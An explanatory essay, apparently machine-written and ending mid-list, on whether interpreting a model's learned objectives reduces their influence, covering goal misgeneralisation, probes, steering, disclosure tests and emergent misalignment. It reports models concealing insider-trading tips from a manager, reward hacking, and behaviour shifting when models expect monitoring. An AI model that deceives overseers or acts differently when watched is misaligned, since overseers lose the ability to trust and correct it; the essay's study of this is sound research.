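# Whether interpreting a model's learned objectives reduces their influence on its behaviour

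## Learned objectives and the tools that interpret them

Developers shape a machine-learning model's behaviour by running a training process that adjusts its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until the outputs score well. The trained model can have a learned objective, meaning a goal or stable tendency that helps explain its behaviour, whether or not its developers intended it. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what a model computes by studying its internal numbers, not only its outputs. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) lists discovering a system's goals and plans as one of the main reasons the field matters for AI safety.

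A standard example of an unintended objective comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent dodged and jumped as competently as before. But it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, because it had learned something close to "move right".

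Suppose an investigator looks inside this network and establishes that it steers right regardless of where the coin is. The question is whether finding and explaining this objective weakens its influence on the model's behaviour, or whether any change comes from what people do with the explanation afterwards. An objective's influence is the amount a behaviour changes when one removes the objective and holds everything else fixed. Explaining the objective does not seem to weaken it in the CoinRun agent, because the investigator's report leaves the agent's weights unchanged. Language models, however, can take the report as input. Developers can put a description of a model's own objective into its prompt or training text, which is called disclosure, and the effect is not obvious in advance.

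### How training leaves an unintended objective

The CoinRun agent was trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts and the training algorithm, using only the total reward, adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring actions more likely. In the training levels, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" led to the same moves and the same scores, so the reward did not favour weights that produced one goal over weights that produced the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines this situation as goal-environment ambiguity and proves that training under it may yield an agent that keeps its abilities but pursues the unintended goal once conditions change.

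The goal the network picks up then depends on what it learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect it to learn a proxy (a goal that coincides with the intended one during training) when the proxy uses simpler features or gives reward more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced creatures who care more about food and love. In another of their experiments, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze was given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nobody had decided that colour should matter more than shape.

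Training data in which the two goals call for different behaviour helps a good deal. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere.

Goal misgeneralisation is now the usual name for this failure. The older term "mesa-objective" comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They used "base objective" for the criterion by which training selects among possible models, and "mesa-objective" (from the Greek for "below") for the criterion by which a trained model selects among its own possible outputs. By their definition, only an optimiser, a system that internally searches through options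 and scores them, has a mesa-objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but has no mesa-objective because it does not search. They also point out that once training stops, the model's outputs depend only on what the weights compute, and no longer on the base objective. It is hard to establish whether a given language model runs an internal search, and the question about influence does not depend on the answer, so the looser term "learned objective" is more useful here.

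Misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. A faulty reward can lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well by means its designers did not intend. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), which uses the related term "specification gaming", notes that training on feedback may reward the appearance of correctness instead of success at the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but did not make their answers more accurate.

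Released products show milder versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a growing habit, in the company's models from GPT-5.1 onwards, of using goblins and gremlins as metaphors. The cause was a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets in the company's audit, that reward tended to score answers with the creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, yet over training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples that did not use it. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, however, and it also had the habit, so staff added an instruction against it to the prompt of Codex, the company's coding tool. A verbal tic is barely an objective,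 and the company found its source by comparing outputs and rewards, not by reading the network's internals. It is still a small instance of the pattern at issue, because the diagnosis did not remove the habit from a model that had already begun training on the old data, and the company needed a separate measure to suppress it.

### Three senses of having an objective

People who say that a model "has" an objective may be describing only a pattern in its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that it is legitimate to ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a numerical measure on this idea, which can be applied without examining the system's internals. In its example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right, and the measure is how much better one can predict the mouse by assuming that it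 is after the cheese, with some level of competence, than by guessing at random. If the mouse heads towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a random guess, so its goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a two-way choice, and one that moves at random scores zero.

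Language models show objectives in this sense too. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate a text-based grid to a goal square. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the agent still collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers conjecture that training taught the model to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt's stated goal did not fully suppress this association.

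A stronger claim is that something inside the network represents the goal and causes the behaviour. An investigator would naturally look for it in the activations, the numbers that a network computes while it processes a particular input. (The weights stay the same from one input to the next.) Chalmers makes a similar distinction, in which a standing belief or desire would be encoded in the weights and an active one in the activations. He also warns that an active concept is not yet a goal. A system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. The goal may also not be represented at all. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied agents trained on CoinRun and concluded that the agents' internal state appears not to represent the coin.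 If so, an investigator who assumed that the agents did represent it, perhaps with the wrong value attached, would have been looking for something absent.

Finally, a language model may be able to state a goal, which the CoinRun agent cannot do. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows from economics the distinction between stated preferences, the principles a model expresses in reply to general questions, and revealed preferences, the pattern in its choices in concrete cases. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that the two often diverge. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) therefore had twenty models from ten providers carry out the tasks they chose, so that their choices had consequences. A statement counts as introspection only if it is accurate and was caused by the state it describes.

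An outsider's knowledge of a goal, the model's ability to report it, and the goal's loss of influence can each occur without the others, so each needs separate evidence. A person can know that an agent runs to the right even though the agent cannot report it, and a language model might describe its own bias correctly and still act on it.

### If goals depend on the observer

Dennett, as summarised by Xu and Rivera (2024) in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, holds roughly that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, and that we can only say how well the description fits. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a similar doubt about both behavioural and internal tests. A mouse in a maze might have the goal of eating this piece of cheese, eating any cheese, or not being hungry, and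 all three goals predict the same run. Looking inside the mouse may not settle which goal it has, because different mechanisms can produce the same pursuit and because part of a goal may lie outside the mouse. For example, a mouse that only registers "something yellow" can still be directed at cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is limited evidence about goals inside language models, because raw weights are hard to interpret and most work on those goals uses activations instead. Rajcic and Søgaard also concede that measures of goal-directedness may have practical value as heuristics.

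The argument about granularity is harder to dismiss. In the CoinRun case, "move right" and "move to a tall, left-facing wall" both describe what the agent did. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments to separate the two, and the results favoured "move right". Rival descriptions can therefore sometimes be tested, but there will always be finer ones that nobody has tested.

If the sceptics are right, researchers can still study influence by measuring a specific behaviour, such as how often the agent runs past the coin, without calling it a "goal". They can test whether that rate changes when an investigator writes an explanation, when someone gives the explanation to the model, or when someone edits the part of the network that the explanation identifies. These rates do not depend on whether anybody calls the agent goal-directed. However, researchers could not say that an edit removed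 *the* objective, because that would assume only one description is correct. Even if a behaviour disappears from the tested situations, a pattern that fits a similar description may well continue in others.

### Objectives that outlast the training that produced them

Developers usually train a model in several stages. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used 108 maze agents to test whether the last stage overwrites what a model learned earlier. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. Twelve had only this stage of training, and the other 96 had a second stage, in which the goal object was sometimes the same and sometimes different. The researchers then put every agent into 276 kinds of new maze, one for each pair of 24 objects, and counted how often it reached each object first over 100 episodes.

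The agents' choices were orderly, though nothing in training required them to be. When the researchers gave each object a single score per agent, the scores predicted which of two objects the agent would favour in about 90% of held-out clear-cut comparisons.

Early goals also persisted. An agent that learned to seek a blue diamond and then a cross still favoured blue or diamond-shaped things. When the two goals shared a feature, the first interfered with the second. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses came to value red more, and valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained on red crosses alone.

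Brown and Young explain both effects with a model in which every colour and shape has a value, an object is worth the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal is worth some fixed amount. In a simplified version, the values of the goal's features rise equally fast and the fixed amount is 2. Training on red diamonds then gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, so training on red crosses adds only 1 more, split equally between red and cross. The agent finishes with red at 1.5 and cross at 0.5, whereas training on red crosses from scratch would have given cross a value of 1. Diamond stays at 1 because it isn't a feature of the second goal.

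The full model correctly predicted the favoured object in 87.7% of clear-cut cases. A version that used only the last stage was correct in 77.3%, and one that included both stages but ignored their order was correct in 87.1%. This suggests that an agent's history matters a lot but the order of events adds little. These results come from toy mazes, one network design and one training run per agent, so they may not carry over to language models. They do cast doubt on the common hope that a developer who finds an unwanted objective can remove it simply by training for a better one.

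### Reading a direction and subtracting it

The alternative is to edit the network directly, which relies on a handful of tools. At any one step, a large model's activations form a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers often find that a recognisable concept or trait corresponds to a direction, called a feature, which is a fixed pattern of how much each number goes up or down relative to the others.

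If an activation has only three numbers, (5, 5, 1), and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) represents "the goal is to the right", the feature's value is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results: 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 + 0 × 1 = 7. A probe is a small classifier that learns such a calculation from examples, in this case activations that researchers have labelled by where the goal was. A linear probe uses a weighted sum like the one above, and a non-linear probe can combine the numbers in more complicated ways.

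Subtracting 7 times the direction removes the feature and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 1), which gives a reading of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. This is ablation, which means taking out a feature or component to see what changes without it. In steering, researchers add or subtract a chosen amount of the direction while the model runs. For example, subtracting it twice gives (3.8, 3.4, 1) and lowers the reading from 7 to 5. Calculating the original reading left the activation at (5, 5, 1), so the later layers would have run as before; only the subtraction changes their input.

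A probe finds only what its builders thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is meant to avoid this limit. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of features from a long list, with nearly all of them at zero for any one input. For example, it might rewrite (5, 5, 1) as 7 units of the direction above plus 1 unit of another. Researchers label the features afterwards by looking at which inputs activate each one and guessing what it means, so the labels can be wrong.

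Subtracting a direction from a model's activations changes its behaviour only if later layers use that direction, and reading information accurately from the activations does not guarantee that they do. Arghal and colleagues trained probes on their grid-navigating model to recover its internal map. A non-linear probe identified the contents of the squares with up to 75.7% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe, which suggests that no single direction held the information. The recovered map was imprecise, but on average it placed the goal within two squares of its true position, and 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal according to it. In preliminary experiments, the researchers then replaced activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the agent stood elsewhere. Replacing a single layer's activations at the text positions where the probes had read the map did not change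 the agent's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced all the layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its answer.

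## Why an explanation might or might not weaken a goal, and how to test it

The idea that explaining a goal could weaken it comes mostly from work on people. In 1895 Sigmund Freud and Josef Breuer assumed that neurotic symptoms would disappear if patients became aware of their repressed memories. Later psychoanalysts came to see insight as involving feeling as well as knowledge, but many therapists still regard it as one of the main ways therapy works.

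### What happens when people learn their own motives

In *Association Between Insight and Outcome of Psychotherapy* (2018), Jennissen, Huber and colleagues pooled 22 studies selected from 13,849 records, with 23 separate estimates covering 1,112 people. They defined insight as a patient's understanding of how past and present experiences connect, of their own typical relationship patterns, and of how trouble with other people relates to their emotions and symptoms. The average correlation between insight and outcome was 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.40), which means that differences in insight are associated with about 10% of the variation in outcome. The correlation is about as strong as the one between outcome and the quality of the patient's relationship with the therapist.

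The estimates ranged from −0.08 in a study of cognitive behavioural therapy to 0.68 in a study of counselling, and 11 of the 23 were not statistically significant on their own. A bigger problem is that a correlation cannot show that insight caused the improvement. Patients whose symptoms ease may find it easier to reflect on themselves, or some third change, such as better relationships, may produce both the insight and the recovery. Jennissen and colleagues argue that, for a stronger case, therapy would have to change both insight and outcome, the change in insight would have to come first and predict the change in outcome, and the benefit of therapy would have to shrink after accounting for insight. In an editorial on their work, *Insight Into Insight in Psychotherapy* (2018), Høglend similarly argues that an association with outcome is necessary but not sufficient to show that insight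 causes improvement.

Researchers can better test whether interpretations cause change by choosing at random which patients receive them. They have done this with transference work, in which therapist and patient explore the patient's thoughts and feelings about the therapist and may link them to the patient's other relationships. *Manual for transference work scale; a micro-analytical tool for therapy process analyses* describes a trial in which 52 patients had therapy with such interpretations and 48 had it without them. Høglend reports that in his own group's research, transference work substantially increased insight during therapy and outcomes then improved.

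*The first experimental study of transference work–in teenagers (FEST–IT)* reported less encouraging results. Researchers randomly assigned 69 depressed adolescents to 28 weeks of therapy with or without transference work. Both groups improved a great deal, but they did not differ significantly on the primary measure during treatment or over the following year.

In May 2007, the news media widely covered an academic study of racial bias among professional basketball referees. Using new data, Pope, Price and Wolfers (2013), in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, found that the bias persisted until the coverage and disappeared afterwards. They thought this was most likely because individual referees changed how they made decisions once they knew about the bias. The 2018 journal version, published under the same title, is more cautious and includes adjustments by players among the possible mechanisms.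 The referees had also learned that the public knew about the bias, which would give them a reason to behave differently even if the underlying tendency remained.

People can know about a bias and still have it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who has just measured the lines will correctly say they are equal but still see them as unequal, and may misjudge a similar drawing if they don't think to measure it. A language model that has read a description of its own goal could be in the same position.

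An explanation might also work through suggestion. Doctors who used hypnosis commanded their patients to stop having symptoms, whereas Freud's free association was supposed to let patients understand what the symptoms meant. In its exhibition on Freud, the Library of Congress asks whether analysts still relied on suggestion after they gave up overt commands. If they did, a patient might improve because an authority offered a confident explanation, whether or not it was true. Testing the effect of a true explanation therefore requires comparing it with a false one.

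### Psychoanalysis applied to machines

Scott Alexander compares unconscious drives with mesa-optimisers in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bruce Fink's introduction to Lacanian psychoanalysis. He imagines a robot whose programmers reward it for getting strawberries into a bucket. It learns to throw red things at light sources, because in training the strawberries were the only red things and the glint of the bucket was the brightest light. After training, it throws strawberries at a streetlight, then rips off a passing man's red nose and throws that too. The programmers also connect a language model and reward it for repeating that it is a strawberry-picking robot. The robot now describes itself that way, and it visits a robot psychiatrist to complain of a strange compulsion to rip off noses.

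Alexander admits that he did not understand Fink's book, so the comparison is better treated as an illustration than as a theory. It is useful because the robot learned to describe itself and to throw things through different training, and nothing in the story connects the two. If the psychiatrist told the robot that it throws red things at lights, it could learn to repeat that sentence too, but it would keep throwing them unless the part of the network that controls the throwing also used the sentence. Interpretations don't always help people either. In one of Fink's cases, as Alexander retells it, a patient broke down when his therapist suggested what a dream might mean, and later did fine with a therapist who avoided such topics.

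*Machine Psychoanalysis*, an essay published by the American Psychoanalytic Association, proposes a framework for assessing AI systems and treating them when their development goes wrong. According to the essay, when a model is shown its own chain of reasoning with some context, it often appears surprised and produces what looks like insight. The essay does not measure whether the model then behaves differently. It also suggests that conversation might repair a passing state, but that repairing a persistent trait would require changing the training data.

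Boisnard (2026), in *The Algorithmic Unconscious*, is more pessimistic. He uses the title phrase for the structural influences on a model's output that neither the model nor its users can examine. His main example is tokenisation, the step that cuts text into the units a model processes. In a set of parallel sentences, Arabic needed between 1.6 and nearly 4 times as many units as English, depending on the tokeniser. He argues that a model cannot reflect on its biases and change them, whereas a patient in psychoanalysis can, at least in principle, become conscious of something repressed. He concludes that the model's unconscious is "without cure" and that only outside intervention can make a difference.

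This conclusion fits tokenisation well. A model could have a perfect account of how its tokeniser treats Arabic and still receive the text in the same pieces, because the tokeniser splits the text before the network runs. The conclusion applies less clearly to learned goals, which act through the same network that processes the prompt, so a description in the prompt might affect them. Boisnard's experiments concern tokenisation and do not test this. He also lists technical audits among the outside interventions that can help, but an audit that ends with a report does not by itself change the model.

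### Why reading alone changes nothing

In the earlier example, calculating a reading of 7 did not change the activation, and the same is true of any reading r. A model's weights θ and input x determine P(y | x, θ), the probability of each possible output y. Because r is not fed back into the network, calculating it does not change these probabilities.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes how a standard language model with fixed weights generates text. The text so far determines the model's internal state, which determines a score for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A selection rule then picks one token, sometimes at random, so two runs can produce different answers from the same state. Reading the activations doesn't affect any of these steps, including the random choice.

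The human evidence does not conflict with this argument, because a patient who gains insight has changed. Reading a model's activations is more like a therapist working out what drives a patient and writing it in a file the patient never sees, which nobody would expect to cure the patient. The studies of insight are relevant when a model is given an explanation, but even then the comparison is loose, because a patient remembers the conversation and a model with fixed weights keeps nothing from its prompt once the text is gone.

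Asking a model about its goals, unlike reading its activations, adds the question to the model's input. In a guessing game, Shkolnikov told two models with public weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten numbered options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a secret choice that the others lacked. When he then asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across the ten. When the prompt had named a secret choice beforehand, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. So a model can retain an existing choice, but it will also report a choice when it has not made one. Asking a model about its goals may therefore create part of the answer.

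All this applies to a model whose weights and inputs stay the same, but developers who have an explanation will usually change one or the other.

### How an explanation can still have an effect

Developers can show an explanation to the model, or use it to edit the network, train the model further, or decide which model to release. A model may also behave differently because it predicts that someone will read its activations.

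An edit, such as subtracting the direction that encodes the goal, does not require the model to understand the explanation. But the explanation must correctly identify where the goal is encoded, or the edit will miss the goal or damage something else.

Telling a model about its learned goal changes the input x but not the weights θ. A sentence in the prompt can alter every activation that follows it, so we can't rule out from first principles that disclosure will weaken the goal. Even if it does, the accuracy of the explanation may not be the reason, because a model might treat any description of a fault as an instruction to avoid that fault, even one it doesn't have.

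Further training changes the model's parameters, θ. Developers can use an explanation to choose better training examples, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in a few CoinRun levels. Developers can also train a model to report its own goal, or train it on documents about reward hacking. Such training could weaken the goal, leave it unchanged or strengthen it, and the outcome isn't obvious in advance.

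Choosing which model to release does not change any model. Suppose two candidates are equally capable and a probe finds signs of an unwanted goal in only one. If the developers release the other, users encounter less of the unwanted behaviour, but the goal influences the unreleased model as much as before.

The effect of monitoring a model's activations is easy to confuse with the effect of the model expecting to be monitored. If the prompt or the training text mentions that researchers monitor its activations, the model may behave better because of that text, whether or not anyone is monitoring it. To separate the two effects, researchers could mention monitoring in a random half of their test runs and independently choose a random half to monitor.

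Shkolnikov's experiments make it plausible that such an expectation matters. In his scenario, adapted from earlier work on deception, the model plays Alpha, an automated trading system that has bought shares after a confidential tip about a merger. A manager, Amy, asks whether Alpha received non-public information before the announcement. In some versions of the prompt, Amy knows only what is in Alpha's report; in others, she has already seen the tip. Shkolnikov compared the probabilities of the concealing answer and the truthful one, without letting the model write freely. When the answer had no effect on the money, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen in the versions where Amy had not seen the tip.

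Those averages depend strongly on how the questions were worded. The differences were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. Amy's knowledge of a tip is also quite different from a monitor on the model's activations. The result still shows that these models' answers depend on how the prompt describes another party's knowledge.

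### Measuring influence

Any of these routes might make an unwanted behaviour rarer, but a rarer behaviour does not prove that the goal has lost influence. Influence, as defined earlier, is the difference between two rates, with everything else the same on both sides:

I = P(behaviour with the goal intact) − P(behaviour with the goal removed)

In an invented example, a company fine-tunes a travel assistant and accidentally gives it a goal of sending customers to one hotel chain. Researchers also have a twin model, trained the same way but without the examples that produced the goal. They count how often each model picks the chain when a cheaper hotel would suit the customer equally well, both in chats, where the model gives advice, and in bookings, where it makes the reservation itself. In both settings, the assistant picks the chain 60% of the time and the twin 10%, so the goal's influence,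 I, is 50 percentage points. The twin's 10% presumably reflects ordinary mistakes.

The researchers then run six versions of the test, which experimenters call arms, on both models:

- In the "no reading" arm, they leave the models alone.
- In the "reading only" arm, a probe calculates and stores its readings while the models work.
- In the "true disclosure" arm, a note in the prompt tells the model that it favours this chain.
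- In the "false disclosure" arm, a note of the same length and tone tells the model that it favours hotels near airports.
- In the "located edit" arm, they subtract the direction that seems to carry the goal.
- In the "random edit" arm, they subtract a randomly chosen direction by the same amount.

The invented results, in percentages for the rates and percentage points for I, are as follows.

| Arm | Chats: assistant | Chats: twin | Chats: I | Bookings: assistant | Bookings: twin | Bookings: I |
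|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reading | 60 | 10 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Reading only | 60 | 10 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| True disclosure | 15 | 5 | 10 | 55 | 5 | 50 |
| False disclosure | 52 | 2 | 50 | 52 | 2 | 50 |
| Located edit | 14 | 10 | 4 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Random edit | 58 | 8 | 50 | 58 | 8 | 50 |

The false note makes the assistant pick the chain less often, by 8 points. But it has the same effect on the twin, which never had the goal, so I stays at 50. Perhaps any criticism makes a model more careful about its recommendations. Someone who looked only at the assistant's behaviour would wrongly conclude that the false note had weakened the goal, which the note did not mention.

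With the true note, I falls to 10 in chats but stays at 50 in bookings, so the note has suppressed the goal only in chats. Researchers who tested only chats would conclude that the explanation had removed most of the goal's influence. They could discover the mistake only by measuring I in several settings, preferably including some very different from those where they first noticed the problem.

In chats, the true note lowered the assistant's rate by 45 points and the false note lowered it by 8, so about 37 points of the true note's effect depend on it being about the right thing. Subtracting a random direction provides a similar comparison for the edit. If it had reduced I as much as subtracting the located direction did, the researchers would have no reason to think they had found the goal.

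Although theory already predicts the result, an arm in which researchers only read the activations can catch mistakes in the equipment, such as software that slightly alters the activations as it records them. Counting answers would be a weak check because, with 1,000 requests, a rate of 60% is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction. Comparing the output probabilities directly is better, since these should match apart from rounding.

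The second term in the formula is hard to measure in a real model. If nobody planted the goal, there is no twin without it, so researchers have to approximate one by ablating whatever they believe carries the goal. If their explanation is incomplete, they can underestimate the goal's influence. Suppose the ablation removes only half of the hotel goal's effect, and the rate falls to 35% instead of 10%. They would calculate I as 25 points when it is really 50.

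### Testing whether the description is right

The researchers may have described the goal incorrectly even if the value of I is large and accurate. One way to check is to change the situation so that the described goal would favour the opposite behaviour. Shkolnikov tried this in the trading scenario, using an objective he put in the prompt.

In one condition the prompt included the sentence "Your objective is to maximise quarterly returns", and in the other it gave Alpha no objective. Shkolnikov also varied which reports caused the trade to be reversed and its gains lost. Sometimes these were reports that named a non-public source, and sometimes they were reports that failed to name one. The objective's influence on concealment, I, is the change in concealment when the objective is added to the prompt. If the models were pursuing returns, I should be positive when concealment protected the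 gains and negative when it lost them.

The objective increased the preference for concealment in all eight of Shkolnikov's comparisons across question framings and payoffs. With positively framed questions, it increased Gemma's preference by 12 percentage points when concealment preserved the gains and by 3 points when concealment forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points.

One possible explanation is that talk of maximising returns makes the models write like a shady trader, and that shady traders in the training text tend to hide things whether or not it pays. The payoff may still have mattered somewhat, because the effect was smaller when concealment was costly. Suppose association increases concealment by a fixed amount, while profit-seeking increases it when it pays and reduces it equally when it doesn't. For Gemma, association would then account for 7.5 points and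 profit-seeking for 4.5, giving a 12-point effect when concealment pays and a 3-point effect when it doesn't. For Qwen, the figures would be 6.5 and 2.5. This arithmetic is crude, but on these assumptions most of the effect comes from association rather than profit-seeking.

Shkolnikov describes the comparison as exploratory. He included questions to check whether the models understood how the report would affect the gains, and their answers fell below his standard in the conditions the comparison relies on. A model that misunderstood the payoff might conceal the tip and lose money by doing so, even though it was trying to make as much as it could. The objective also came from the prompt, and one learned in training might work differently.

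The method would still be a sensible addition to the hotel test. Suppose the researchers' explanation is that the assistant picks the chain because it wants to earn commission and that chain pays the most. They could change the prompt so that a rival chain pays more. If the assistant still picked the original chain, and could correctly state which one paid more, the explanation would be wrong. A note telling the assistant to stop chasing commission would then probably do little, because commission was never its goal.

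## Experiments that locate a goal and then alter it

One arm of the hypothetical hotel test subtracts the direction that seems to represent the goal. Researchers have made edits of this kind to small game-playing agents and to language models. They look for something in the network that appears to guide its behaviour, change it, and count how often the behaviour occurs afterwards.

### A maze-solving agent and its cheese

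Besides the CoinRun agent, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of these agents, a network with about 3.5 million weights. During its training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead. It had apparently learned both the intended goal of reaching the cheese and an unintended goal of reaching the corner.

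The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model using three distances correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that the agent is attracted to cheese that is visually close, even if the walk is long.

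The network takes in a picture of the maze, and its activations form grids, called channels, that roughly keep the picture's layout. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 in total. The researchers plotted these channels for mazes with the cheese in different places and found eleven whose high values moved with the cheese.

A channel can track the position of the cheese without affecting the agent's moves. To check whether the eleven channels affect them, Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze but replaced the channels' values with those from another. If the channels pass on only the position of the cheese, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, and values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should redirect the agent. Over 200 mazes, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases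 when the cheese was elsewhere and in 11% when it was in the same place. This suggests that the channels affect the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, but also carry other information about the maze.

This comparison is a good control for what the channels represent, because both conditions disturb the same eleven channels. It does not show the effect of disturbing eleven other channels, and the main text reports no such test.

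The researchers then gave the network a false cheese position by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a strength they had chosen by trial on one maze. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation.

The redirection worked best for squares near the route from the agent's starting point to the top-right corner. The researchers scored each target square by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct route to it. For example, a three-step route with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 scores the cube root of 0.27, or about 0.65. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also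 track the cheese, and the eleven channels do not fully explain even this one goal. The agent sometimes ignores real cheese, so it is unsurprising that it sometimes ignored the false position too.

The edit also may not have altered a goal. The researchers made a "cheese vector" by taking the difference between the network's activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it. When they subtracted this vector while the network ran, the agent became much less likely to move towards the cheese at the forks of 100 mazes, and it often behaved as if it could not see any cheese. The edit may have stopped the agent from detecting the cheese without changing its goal of reaching it.

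Mini and colleagues made a similar vector for the top-right corner. Adding it made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so. This result bears most directly on whether locating an unintended goal helps to weaken it, because the corner was the unintended goal. With this method, the researchers could weaken the agent's pursuit of cheese and strengthen its pursuit of the corner, but not the reverse.

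### When a probe reads the situation instead of the goal

A later, preliminary experiment had less success with activations. One researcher trained an agent with about 5 million weights to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The researcher then trained linear probes to read the agent's current goal from its activations, hoping to change that goal by adding the probes' directions to the activations.

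The probes were accurate, but an easy comparison showed that probes given only the agent's raw input from the game were accurate too. A player's surroundings and inventory usually make the next goal obvious, so a probe can predict it without finding any representation of a goal. Adding the probes' directions to the agent's activations did not make it pursue other goals.

Transplanting weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further on narrower rewards, such as one for killing cows, and moved some of the resulting weights into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the fully retrained copy on the new task.

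The researcher thought the weights more likely strengthened reflexes, such as mining coal whenever it is nearby, than contained a goal the agent could plan towards. Each set of weights was specific to one task, and there seemed to be no shared location where someone could insert an arbitrary new goal. The transplant showed how few weights could produce the new behaviour, but that behaviour came from the extra training, which did not require an explanation of the original agent's goals.

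### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Language models provide a clearer case of an unwanted tendency that researchers can turn up and down. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. Researchers first found it after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced it with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 examples for each.

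Another model graded the models' answers to 44 questions for malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on good advice about the same subjects did not become misaligned. The first model has a stable tendency that nobody intended, which is enough to count as a learned objective here, though it would be a stretch to say that the model wants to do these things.

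To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They proceeded as follows:

1. They calculated how much each feature's average activation on the 44 questions rose after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases.
2. They added each of these features to the original GPT-4o while it answered, to see which ones made it misaligned.
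3. For the most promising 40, they adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and ended up with the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.
4. They looked at the texts that activated these ten features to work out what each one represented.

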